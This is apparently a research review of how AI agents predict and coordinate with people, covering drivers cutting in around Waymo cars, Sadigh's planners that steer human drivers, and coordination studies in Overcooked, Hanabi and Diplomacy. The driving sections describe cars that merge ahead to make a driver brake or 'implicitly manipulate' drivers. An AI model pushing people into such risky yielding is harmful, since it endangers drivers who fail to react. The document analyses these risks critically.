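Traffic recordings suggest that drivers leave less room when they cut in front of an automated car than in front of a human-driven one. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo cars with 3,172 in front of human-driven vehicles nearby. The median gap was 7.58 meters for the Waymo cars and 9.57 meters for the human-driven vehicles. The difference remained among cut-ins at similar speeds. A model trained on how people drive around other human drivers would predict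 too few close cut-ins in front of automated cars.

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car they know won't compete for the gap, or they may feel safe with less room because they have learned that it brakes smoothly and reliably. The recordings don't show what drivers were thinking. Waymo cars also leave more space ahead of them, which may affect the gaps drivers accept.

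The medians make the danger look greater than it is. Gaps under 5 meters were rarer in front of Waymo cars, at 9% of cut-ins compared with 14%, and the drivers who cut in were typically going faster than the Waymo car, so the gap was widening. The measurements are in doubt, however, because one result is impossible under the paper's definitions. The median of the smallest distance during the lane change was 12.1 meters, which is larger than the median gap at the moment of entry.

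Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep at least 2 meters of extra room when other drivers might cut in. If drivers respond to the extra room by cutting in more often, that margin may also need revising.

Researchers disagree about how drivers respond to automated cars. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews research in which drivers merged abruptly in front of automated cars or followed them more closely. It also cites researchers who doubt these findings, including some who argue that drivers respond to how much they trust the technology, regardless of what the car does. If so, a widely reported crash could change how people behave even if the cars kept driving as before.

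*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) found no change in how drivers in a simulator followed other vehicles as the share of automated trucks rose. The share of following time they spent at short gaps fell from 28.5% to 18.1%, but only because they followed trucks more often and kept further back from them.

In theory, pedestrians will take advantage of cautious cars. Alhuraish and colleagues recount how Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to show that if a car always yields, everyone else's best strategy is to go first. *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, describes a man who crosses against the signal because he knows the Waymo car will stop. This example illustrates the argument but doesn't show how common such behavior is.

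Amiri and Hosseinzadeh suggest that people may also pay less attention near a self-driving car. A pedestrian who is exploiting the car is watching it and can still jump back, but an inattentive one might not.

The cars' own driving changes too. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. If people respond differently to more assertive cars, even recordings of how they treated earlier Waymo cars will become a poor guide to how they will behave.

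### Some planners use people's reactions

Since people react to the machine, a planner can choose its actions for the reactions they will cause. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, designed a car that does this. For each plan it considers, u_R, the car predicts the driver's best response, u_H*, and then picks the plan with the best result for itself:

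u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximizes R_H(u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximizes R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R))

R_H is the driver's reward, which the researchers inferred from driving recorded in a simulator, and R_R is the car's reward. The method assumes that the driver can tell what the car will do over the next few moments and responds in the best way.

In simulation, the car merged in front of a driver to make the driver slow down, blocked two lanes so that the driver would move into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the driver would go first. The planner found these maneuvers without anyone programming them. In some tests, the researchers rewarded a particular effect on the driver, such as a lower speed. But the car also merged ahead of the driver when its only goal was to reach its destination quickly.

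*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes a test in which ten people drove in a simulator alongside a car whose reward explicitly included its effect on the driver. All three of the car's maneuvers had the intended effect on average. When the car merged in front of them, people drove more slowly than they otherwise would have, but their speeds didn't exactly match the model's predictions.

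There is a good case for planning this way. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* points out that human drivers also do it when they change lanes. They start to edge over, and the cars in the next lane slow down. Suppose a car needs a 15-meter gap to merge and the traffic leaves only 8 meters between vehicles. If the car predicts that nobody will make room, it will wait until the traffic thins out, and robots that plan this cautiously can stop moving altogether. The black-box learner that never predicted a yielding driver got stuck this way.

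In a lane-change example from Sadigh and colleagues, a car that treats the other driver as a moving obstacle merges behind, while one that expects the driver to brake merges ahead. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018) reports that the second approach was more efficient. It describes the first as physically safe, but defensive and hard for others to read.

### What happens if the driver does not give way

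Merging ahead of another driver may require that driver to brake, while merging behind requires nothing unusual of them. Suppose a car pulls in 10 meters ahead of a driver who is going 5 meters per second faster. If neither vehicle changes speed, they will collide in two seconds. If the model predicts that every driver will brake, the merge will appear perfectly safe. But if 2% of drivers are looking at their phones and don't brake, about one such merge in 50 will end in a crash unless the merging car can get out of the way.

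Sadigh notes that some aggressive drivers will not brake when a car merges in front of them. Markkula and Dogar warn that a car with a wrong model could also require people to do something they can't, such as react faster than is humanly possible. Even a driver who wants to make room may then fail to do so.

The search for the best plan makes these errors more likely to matter, because the planner will favor merges where the model overestimates how readily the driver will yield. Nakamura and colleagues warn that developers mostly evaluate predictors on replayed recordings, which can make a planner overestimate its influence on others. Suppose that human drivers in the recordings usually merge only after the other driver has begun to make room. A model could wrongly learn that merging causes the other driver to yield. A planner that relied on this model would merge without waiting for any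 sign that the other driver will make room.

Sadigh tested how small an error in the driver model could turn a safe plan into a crash. Let δ be the largest difference between the driver's true reward for any course of events and the reward in the model. Because the model could overrate the predicted response and underrate another by up to δ each, the driver might choose any response that the model scores within 2δ of the best. A program searched those responses for the one worst for the car.

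An error δ of 0.11 was enough to cause a violation of the collision-avoidance requirement in a simulated lane change, and 0.025 was enough at an intersection. These numbers are meaningful only in the units of that reward function, so Sadigh also estimated how large the error might be. After 100 questions in which a person chose between two examples of driving, Sadigh set δ at 0.1, with a stated confidence level of 0.74. An error of that size was slightly too small to cause a violation in the lane change, but it was large enough to cause one at the intersection. The test searches for the worst response that the error allows, so it doesn't show how often a driver would respond that way.

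One remedy is to test the driver's reaction before committing to the maneuver. Sadigh describes a planner that considers several possible driving styles and chooses actions that help tell them apart. For example, the car might edge toward the next lane and see whether the driver slows down. In simulation and with real users, this approach identified a driver's style more accurately than passive observation did. The test is only safe if the car can still pull back when the driver does not respond.

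Even when the driver does give way, the car may be imposing on them. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) says that a car optimizing its own reward can "implicitly manipulate" the driver's actions. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that such planners are making cars more aggressive, and proposes that they also consider courtesy, which could discourage a car from cutting people off to save a few seconds. But the car still has to predict how its actions will affect the other driver. If it wrongly predicts that a distracted driver will brake early and gently, the merge will look both courteous and safe to the planner.

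## What happened when agents that excel at games were paired with people?

In driving, it can be hard to tell whether a bad plan came from a wrong prediction or a wrong goal. Cooperative games make this easier because the rules give both players the same score to maximize. If an agent plays well with copies of itself but badly with a person, a wrong goal can't be the cause.

Many of the strongest game-playing agents learned through self-play, which means practicing with copies of themselves. This worked well in competitive games such as Go, even though the agents never played with people during training. It has worked less well when people are partners instead of opponents.

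### Why a partner's mistake costs more than an opponent's

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference with two small games. In the first, one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent assumes that its opponent will make the best reply, so it chooses a branch where it expects 3 points. The opponent makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. Because the agent planned for the reply that was worst for it, any other reply could only help.

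In the second game, both players receive the same points. The agent again assumes that the person will choose well, so it takes the branch that can lead to 8 points. The person makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the game. This time the agent had planned for the best reply, so any other reply could only lower the score.

Suppose the agent also had a safe option worth 5 points whatever the person did. If p is the probability that the person plays their part, aiming for the 8 is worth 1 + 7p points on average, which beats the safe option only if p is above 57%. An agent that assumes a perfect partner treats p as 100% and always aims for the 8.

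### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The researchers built five kitchens. One was so cramped that the cooks easily bumped into each other, and in another they had to move around a ring without blocking each other. In a third, each cook was better placed for a different part of the job. A fourth separated the cooks so that neither could deliver a soup alone, and in the fifth it was quickest to pass onions across a counter.

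The researchers recorded pairs of people playing and kept 12 to 17 games for each kitchen. They used half of the games to train a human behavior model by imitation. The model was a small neural network that estimated how likely a person was to take each of six actions. They used the other half to train a second network of the same kind, which served as a human proxy for testing. Without this separation, some agents would have been tested with the same model they had trained with.

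Both models were crude. They sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made them move at random after three steps in one place. The models scored well below an average person in two of the five kitchens.

Carroll and colleagues compared three kinds of agent that used no human data with three that did. In the first group, one agent learned by self-play, another came from a group of three networks that trained with each other, and the third was a planner that worked out the best joint plan for both cooks and replanned after each step. The second group consisted of a learning agent trained with the imitation model as its partner, a planner that used the imitation model to predict its partner, and the imitation model itself.

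The self-play and group-trained agents did very well when paired with agents like themselves. When paired with the proxy, they struggled to match even the plain imitation model. The agent trained with the imitation model did better than both and came closer to the score of an agent trained with the proxy itself.

Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one of the three learning agents. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about matched the better of the other two agents in the rest. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, and in some kitchens it did better with a person than two people did together.

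The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. In the cramped kitchen, for example, the self-play agent kept to one route for delivering soup even when someone was standing in the way, and people learned to keep clear. In the ring, self-play agents usually expected everyone to travel in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The proxy could not learn to adapt in these ways. A test with a proxy can therefore exaggerate how badly an agent will score with people, without measuring how much work people do to make up for its wrong predictions.

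The result also depended on which games counted. Carroll and colleagues discarded 41 games that were incomplete or in which the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. They guessed that these players were testing the agent's limits, and a robot in a public place would have to deal with such people too. With the 41 games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

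### A crude model helped the learner and trapped the planner

The learning agents' results suggest that even a poor model of people is better than none, but the planners' results do not. Planning took so much computation that Carroll and colleagues could test it in only two kitchens. The planner without human data scored higher with a copy of itself than the self-play agents did with theirs, but its score dropped sharply with the proxy. Its plans assumed that its partner would move as efficiently as possible, and the proxy, like the people it imitated, was much slower.

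The planner scored higher when it had the proxy's exact policy. Replacing that policy with the imitation model could make the score much worse, because the two cooks often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. Yet the imitation model was not very wrong, since it was trained by the same method as the proxy, on recordings of the same kitchens. Carroll and colleagues think it was probably closer to the proxy than to any real person.

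The loops arose because the researchers made both cooks always take the action they rated most highly, which kept the computation manageable. If the planner waits at a narrow gap because it predicts that its partner will go first, and the partner stands still, nothing in the kitchen has changed, so the planner makes the same prediction and waits again. Replanning at every step doesn't help if the planner never lowers its confidence in its model after a failed prediction. Some randomness in either cook's choices would probably have broken many of the loops, so the result applies mainly to planners that rely on a single exact forecast.

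The learning agent had practiced with a partner that acted partly at random, which may have prepared it for surprises. Carroll and colleagues considered whether this variety, rather than the human model's resemblance to people, could explain the model's whole benefit. They thought this unlikely, partly because the group-trained agent had also trained with different partners and still did badly. But a group of three similar networks offers little variety, and later researchers have tried training with far more varied partners.

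### Private codes in Hanabi

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players lay down cards in each of five colors in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees their partner's cards but not their own. Players can communicate only by using a limited supply of hints, and each hint points out all of the partner's cards of one color or one number. Three wrong plays end the game.

Agents trained by self-play give hints extra meanings because they have so few ways to communicate. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of using "blue" to tell a partner to play the first card from the left. A copy of the agent knows this code, but a person will think the hint is about blue cards and may play the wrong one. Other agents don't know the code either. When *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) combined agents from separate training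 runs, the teams scored only slightly above zero.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) offers a partial remedy. Hanabi's colors are interchangeable, so the method relabels them differently for each partner during training, which makes it hard for agents to give "blue" a private meaning. They can still develop some codes, such as using a hint of any color to call for a particular move. Agents trained this way cooperate well with agents from other runs of the same method, a test called cross-play. The paper recommends cross-play as an easier substitute for testing with people.

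Cross-play scores can be a misleading substitute for tests with people. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects published scores for several agents. One averaged 24.0 with itself and 21.1 in cross-play, but only 9.2 with people. The Other-Play agent averaged 24.1 with itself, 22.5 in cross-play and 15.8 with people. The tests with people were small, and conditions varied between studies, but both agents scored much lower with people than in cross-play.

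### People did not prefer the partners they scored well with

Siu and colleagues then had 29 people play three games with the Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows handwritten rules. The players didn't know which was which. The researchers expected the learned agent to score higher and to be more popular. Scores didn't differ significantly, and the players clearly preferred SmartBot, saying they trusted it more, understood it better and found it more reliable. Experienced players rated the learned agent much lower than novices did.

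Three people scored 24 in a game with the learned agent, but all three still preferred SmartBot as strongly as the survey allowed. One of them scored a total of 70 points in three games with the learned agent and only 35 with SmartBot.

Some players complained that the learned agent ignored their hints. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one said. Some found the agent undemanding only because they had given up on working with it. People who have given up on a partner no longer behave like the engaged players in most recordings, so a model trained on those recordings will predict their behavior badly.

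A larger experiment found that learned agents can be popular with people. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) had 241 people each play with two of eight agents. Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that starts from play in which hints have only their literal meaning. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi the simplest of these agents scored 20.5 with copies of itself and 20.4 in cross-play, so it relied on almost no private conventions, but it scored only 13.1 with bots that imitate people.

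In the 2025 experiment, a team's score correlated only weakly with how people rated the agent (0.20, excluding an agent that moved at random). Visible mistakes seemed to affect ratings more. Players could press a button when a move looked questionable, and 43% of the presses that followed a played card were for cards the agent should have known were unplayable. The Other-Play agent made this mistake relatively often and again received low ratings, although it had the best average score of the eight agents when paired with a wide range of other AI agents.

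### Diplomacy and the wrong crowd

In Diplomacy, seven players fight for control of a map of Europe and must form temporary alliances to make progress. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to infer each other's plans from their moves. Everyone gives orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's attack only if the support order exactly matches the attack.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. They first tried it on a two-player version of Diplomacy with the same map and rules, where there is nobody to cooperate with. DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck.

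In the seven-player game, an average player scores one seventh, or 14.3%. One DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games, scored 11.0%. One SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored only 1.1%. Each scored below average when outnumbered, so neither was simply the better player. Two versions of DORA from separate training runs also did badly against each other, scoring 3.2% and 7.5% when each was outnumbered six to one by the other.

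Bakhtin and colleagues explain this by pointing out that allies need to coordinate their orders. Two allies may be equally well off whichever of them attacks, as long as the other one supports. Groups with opposite conventions about who attacks can both play very well, but a player who moves from one group to the other will keep supporting attacks that never come. More self-play doesn't fix this, because the agent already plays well by its own group's conventions.

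### Keeping the agent close to human play

One remedy is to reward an agent for winning but penalize it for playing unlike people. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, first train a policy τ to imitate recorded human play. The agent then looks for a policy π that maximizes

U(π) = u(π) − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the agent's expected reward, and the KL divergence measures how far its policy is from the human one. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. At λ = 0 the agent ignores human habits, and as λ grows it comes closer to pure imitation. The penalty is infinite for any action that has zero probability under the human policy.

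For a single decision in which action a has value Q(a), the best policy is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

If τ makes all actions equally likely, this is the Boltzmann model with β = 1/λ. The method therefore combines the Boltzmann model with a record of what people usually do. Suppose people make a familiar move 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the unusual move is worth 1 point more. The agent makes the unusual move 11% of the time with λ = 10, 23% with λ = 1, and 94% with λ = 0.2.

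Jacob and colleagues tested several values of λ in no-press Diplomacy. With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against imitation agents. With λ = 0.001, it both scored higher and predicted people better than a similar agent with no penalty. DORA's most likely move matched the human move only 29.1% of the time.

The method also improved predictions in chess and Go, though only slightly. For strong amateur chess players, accuracy rose from 53.2% with imitation alone to 54.3%. A model that only copies people's moves misses some of their planning.

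Researchers at Meta then trained an agent called Diplodocus with this kind of penalty. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), Diplodocus treats the other players as a mixture of types, some of whom stick closely to human habits while others play closer to the best move. Diplodocus itself uses a small λ, so it plays to win while expecting others to behave more like people.

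In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. Four agents played 50 games each:

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull toward human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull toward human play | 26% | 3 |
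| BRBot | Best response to a model that imitates people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The ranking adjusts for the strength of opponents and for starting positions. The scores have standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points, so the gap between DORA and the Diplodocus agents is clear, but the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot could be luck. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results don't prove Diplodocus is better than the best human players. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three chose a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

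BRBot used much the same method as the successful learner in Overcooked, but *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why it might be weaker. Imitation models often play worse than the people they copy, so the agent learns to work with a partner that is too weak. The agent can also discover odd moves that make the model play better but would confuse a person, which is another example of the optimizer's curse. A penalty for unusual play keeps the agent nearer to situations that the human data cover.

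Hu and colleagues applied the penalty to Hanabi and tested the resulting agent with people. It outperformed human experts when each played with a varied group of strangers. It also did better than an agent trained simply as the best response to an imitation model when experts played repeatedly with both.

Written conventions can provide the human anchor in place of recorded games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a written guide to the conventions that many Hanabi players use, and had them write programs to play the game. One test partner was a bot that follows those conventions and averages 21.1 points with itself. Agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 24.5 with copies of themselves but only 4.0 with this bot. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 20.3 with it.

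The researchers then trained new agents by self-play with a penalty for departing from the programs' moves. These hybrids scored about 22 with the convention-following bot. They scored between 21 and 22 with human proxies, which are bots trained on human games, from the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) benchmark. Ordinary self-play agents scored 13.6 with the same proxies. No people took part, and the proxies may not reproduce the kind of adaptation that narrowed the gap in Overcooked. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of safe coordination with people in the real world.

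### What a lost point leaves out

These experiments show that an agent with exactly the right goal can fail because it mispredicts its partner. They don't measure how often such failures would hurt anyone, because the worst outcome in each game is a low score. A collision in Overcooked delays the players by a few time steps, whereas a crash in the earlier example of the pedestrian at the curb was a thousand times as bad as waiting.

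Average scores can also hide rare disasters. Suppose one agent always scores 200, while another scores 220 in 99 games out of 100 and zero in the remaining one. The second would rank higher in a comparison of averages, with 217.8. A study might also miss the failure entirely. Each agent in the Diplomacy tournament played 50 games, and an agent that fails completely in 1% of games has a 61% chance of playing that many without such a failure.

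Even in a game, researchers have to decide how heavily to penalize a disaster. Chirra and colleagues gave a Hanabi team zero points if it lost all its lives, while two earlier studies of language models let the team keep the points it had already earned. An agent scored under the second rule has less reason to avoid a risky play late in the game.

A larger penalty for collisions might not have made the self-play cooks safer. An agent that always goes clockwise around the ring, and trains only with copies that do the same, seldom meets anyone coming the other way. It would rarely incur the penalty in training, whatever its size, so it would learn little about avoiding a person who goes counterclockwise.

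## Can training with many kinds of partner replace a model of people?

The agents that did badly with people in Overcooked had practiced with copies of themselves or with a few similar partners. One remedy is to record people and imitate them, but recordings are expensive, and a model trained on them captures only some of the ways people play. Another is to let an agent practice with so many different partners that a person is just one more partner to adapt to. It can't rely on a single convention, because what works with one partner fails with the next, so it has to watch its partner and respond. If this works, nobody needs to collect human data or predict how people will behave.

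### Partners with different habits and skills

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in Overcooked with a method called Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, starting each from different random settings so that it could arrive at its own conventions, such as which way to go around a ring-shaped kitchen. They kept three versions of each agent: untrained, trained to half its final score, and fully trained. They then froze these 96 versions and trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from them. Because the frozen partners didn't adjust, the new agent had to adapt to them.

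With a human proxy, the new agent's team delivered 10.6 soups per game when the training pool included beginners and half-trained agents as well as experts, but only 4.7 when it contained just the experts. Deliveries also rose from 8.4 with 4 agents in the first stage to 10.6 with 32, then barely changed with 128.

In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. Teams with the FCP agent delivered the most soups, ahead of teams with an agent trained on a model that imitates people. Players also preferred the FCP agent to the imitation-trained one, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). The imitation model was trained on about two thirds as much data per kitchen as Carroll and colleagues used, so a better one might have narrowed the gap.

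### Partners with other preferences

Every agent in an FCP pool is trying, with varying skill, to maximize the game's score. This can cause failures with human partners, as Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. In one of their kitchens, the tomatoes are far away, so onion soup is the quickest way to score, and every agent in the pool learned to cook only that. When a person started a tomato soup, the FCP agent put onions in it and made it worthless.

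Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) gives some of the practice partners their own preferences by rewarding each one for certain events in the game, such as picking up a tomato, with randomly chosen weights. A program then keeps the partners whose behavior differs most. The new agent still trains to maximize the real score, so it has to learn to help partners whose preferences differ from that goal. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, the HSP agent's team averaged 278 points and the FCP agent's team 16.

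Yu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward can account for it. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but here the ambiguity about the reward is harmless, because a practice partner only has to act like a person, whatever its reward. But the proof doesn't cover people who adapt to the agent. In practice, designers also have to list the events that partners might care about. A list of ingredients handled and soups served leaves out a person who mainly wants to avoid being bumped into.

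Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, also played with HSP and three other agents. Scores were similar in two of the simpler kitchens. In a kitchen with three pots and both ingredients, teams with HSP averaged 383 points, while teams with the other agents averaged 317 to 324.

### Generated partners

A pool contains only as many partners as someone has trained. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to produce more, called GAMMA. One neural network compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers that summarize a player's style, and another turns any 16 numbers into a way of playing. New numbers give new partners, including blends of the recorded ones. The recordings can come from programs, people or both.

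Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people in two kitchens. These are the average scores for five of the agents:

| Practice partners | Human data | Onion kitchen | Onion and tomato kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP pool | No | 26 | 34 |
| GAMMA, from the FCP pool | No | 58 | 65 |
| GAMMA, from a more varied pool | No | 81 | 88 |
| Model that imitates people | Yes | 54 | 85 |
| GAMMA, from the more varied pool, shifted toward human play | Yes | 91 | 93 |

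The agent trained on an imitation model scored at least twice as much as the FCP agent in both kitchens, which reverses the 2021 result. Liang and colleagues trained 8 agents for their FCP pool instead of 32. But when Strouse and colleagues tried 8, deliveries with the proxy fell by only about 14%, so the smaller pool probably doesn't explain the whole reversal.

Training with generated partners worked very well even without human data. Adding human data raised the score by 10 points in the onion kitchen but by only 5 in the other, which is a small gain given standard errors of about 3 points on each score.

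A generator also can't produce behavior that is missing from its recordings. Another version of GAMMA learned from a pool of partners that never used tomatoes, and it averaged only 35 points in the kitchen with both ingredients.

### Partners chosen to expose weaknesses

An agent may learn little from most generated partners because it already plays well with them. An adversary, a second program that picks difficult partners, could make practice more useful. But if the adversary is trained only to lower the team's score, it will pick partners that are no help to any teammate. In one test in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025), such an adversary favored a partner that stood still in a corner.

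Their method, called GOAT, rewards the adversary for regret instead:

regret = partner's score with its own copy − partner's score with the agent

Suppose a partner scores 100 with a copy of itself and 40 with the agent. The regret is the difference, 60, so the agent has something to learn. A partner that stands still scores zero with a copy of itself, so its regret can't be above zero. The adversary can choose only among partners that a GAMMA-style generator produces, which keeps it from creating saboteurs.

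In a study with 40 people, the GOAT agent scored 38% higher than the previous best method in the kitchen with both ingredients. In the onion kitchen, their scores were not significantly different. This kind of search is useful for safety because it looks for the partners an agent handles worst, but it can't find a human habit that the generator never produces.

### Different kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the kitchen instead of the partner. They trained their agent by ordinary self-play in a huge variety of randomly generated kitchens. Because the pots are in different places in different kitchens, habits that work almost anywhere, such as keeping out of a partner's way, are more useful than a private rule such as "I always use the left pot."

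Agents trained by FCP in a single kitchen scored zero in 100 new kitchens. Jha and colleagues then had 80 people play, 40 in each of two kitchens. Their agent had never trained in either kitchen, but it scored higher than an FCP agent that had. It scored lower than E3T, a method that trains with a partly random partner and learns to predict the partner's actions. People still rated the new agent's cooperation more highly, and it collided with them least often.

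Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained self-play agents across many kitchens and kept early, middle and late versions of six of them as frozen partners. A new agent then practiced with these 18 partners, again across many kitchens, and also had to predict the next state of the game. The agent's own action is already known, so a good prediction depends largely on predicting what its partner will do.

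Seventy-three people played with six agents in random order, for 200 time steps each, in the ring and onion-passing kitchens from the original Overcooked experiment. On average, the new agent scored significantly higher than each of the other five, although it had never trained in those kitchens and four of them had. Players also rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

None of the six agents had trained on human data, so the study shows which method works best without such data, but not whether adding it would have helped further, as it did for Liang and colleagues.

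The best agent also used, in effect, a model of its partner. It predicted people's movements better than chance, and its scores with other agents fell when the researchers removed the prediction task. Its internal state contained a rough estimate of its partner's skill, which loosely matched the Overcooked experience people reported. In one situation, it put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled enough to finish that soup, but used the onion to complete a soup in another pot if its partner was a beginner.

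*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives its agent an explicit model of its partner. The agent sorts practice partners into types, predicts what each type would do next, and shifts its belief toward the types whose predicted actions best match what its current partner does. The update allows for partners who change strategy during a game. Such agents can learn about behavior without recordings of people, but they learn it from artificial partners, so it may be wrong about people.

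### Are the partners varied in the ways people are?

A more varied pool of training partners doesn't always produce an agent that works better with people. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in each pool differed in the actions they would take in the same situation, with zero meaning identical behavior. Their own pool scored 0.30. A rival method called CoMeDi, which trains partners to be incompatible with each other, scored 0.43, but its agent did worse with people. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because only Zhang and colleagues' agent trained in many kitchens. Still, a partner that behaves strangely can raise the score without resembling any real person.

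People also react slowly and overlook things, whatever their preferences. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, built these limits into practice partners for a version of Lunar Lander in which one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters. On average, each partner takes 80 to 110 milliseconds to process what it sees and 60 to 80 more to act, then must pause before its next action. It also misses small changes in speed and tilt.

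Agents trained with these partners matched the strongest alternatives when paired with unfamiliar programs. Simmons and colleagues have designed a test with people but have not yet reported its results. Their method still relies on a partial model of people because it needs published measurements of human reactions and perception, though it doesn't need recordings of people playing the game.

### Does success with a proxy predict success with people?

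Agents sometimes rank the same with a human proxy as they do with people. In the 2021 study, the FCP agent came first with both. But the GOAT agent led in both kitchens with a proxy and in only one with people. In an onion-only kitchen, HSP scored no higher than its closest rival with a proxy but significantly higher with people. Yu and colleagues found that the proxies' movements covered only a narrow part of what real players did.

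These tests also unfairly favor an agent trained on an imitation model, since the proxy is usually another imitation model. Liang and colleagues found that the version of GAMMA shifted toward human play did little better than such an agent when paired with a proxy, but with people in the onion kitchen it scored 91 and the other agent scored 54. A proxy can help researchers reject a very bad agent with little effort, but it is a poor way to choose between good ones.

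Average scores can be misleading even when the partners are real people. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people gradually took over more of the deliveries from an agent, but the team's score stayed the same and so did not reflect how they had adapted to the agent. Collisions are a more direct measure of safety, and Jha and colleagues' results show that the highest-scoring agent need not be the one that collides least. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also counted collisions per delivery in a study with 40 people, and reports that its method reduced them.

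*PopGen* (2026) shows how an average can hide a complete failure. It paired agents with scripted partners that do only part of the job. When the partner filled the pot and started it cooking, the FCP agent served about three soups per game. When the partner filled the pot but never started it, the agent served none in 50 games, because it never started the pot either. The average over these two partners is about 1.5 soups, which looks only mediocre. Even if none of the 73 people in the study by Zhang and colleagues had encountered such a failure, it could still happen with up to 4% of similar people, at 95% confidence.

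### Self-play on the road

Driving programs can also learn from artificial partners. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a single policy to control all the road users in a simulator called Gigaflow, without recordings of human driving. *SPACeR* (2025) credits Gigaflow with showing that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving, but warns that policies trained only to maximize reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. For example, two copies of a policy might settle who goes first at a narrow gap by a rule that no human driver knows.

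Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) kept self-play closer to human driving by penalizing departures from a small set of recorded examples, much as the Diplomacy researchers did. *SPACeR* instead rewards the policy for driving in ways that are likely under a large model of recorded traffic, and reports results competitive with the best imitation methods.

*TerraZero* (2026) objects that tying a policy to recorded driving keeps it from exploring beyond the recordings. This limit could matter in emergencies, which are rare in recordings. In ordinary traffic, where other drivers rely on shared habits, staying close to the recordings is more likely to help.

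Artificial road users can also be unrealistic in basic ways. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's pedestrians, cyclists and cars all moved according to the same equations, which describe a steered vehicle. A real pedestrian can stop dead or step sideways. *SHRED* gives each type its own way of moving, goals and rewards, but it still uses no human recordings, so its designers have to decide what pedestrians want.

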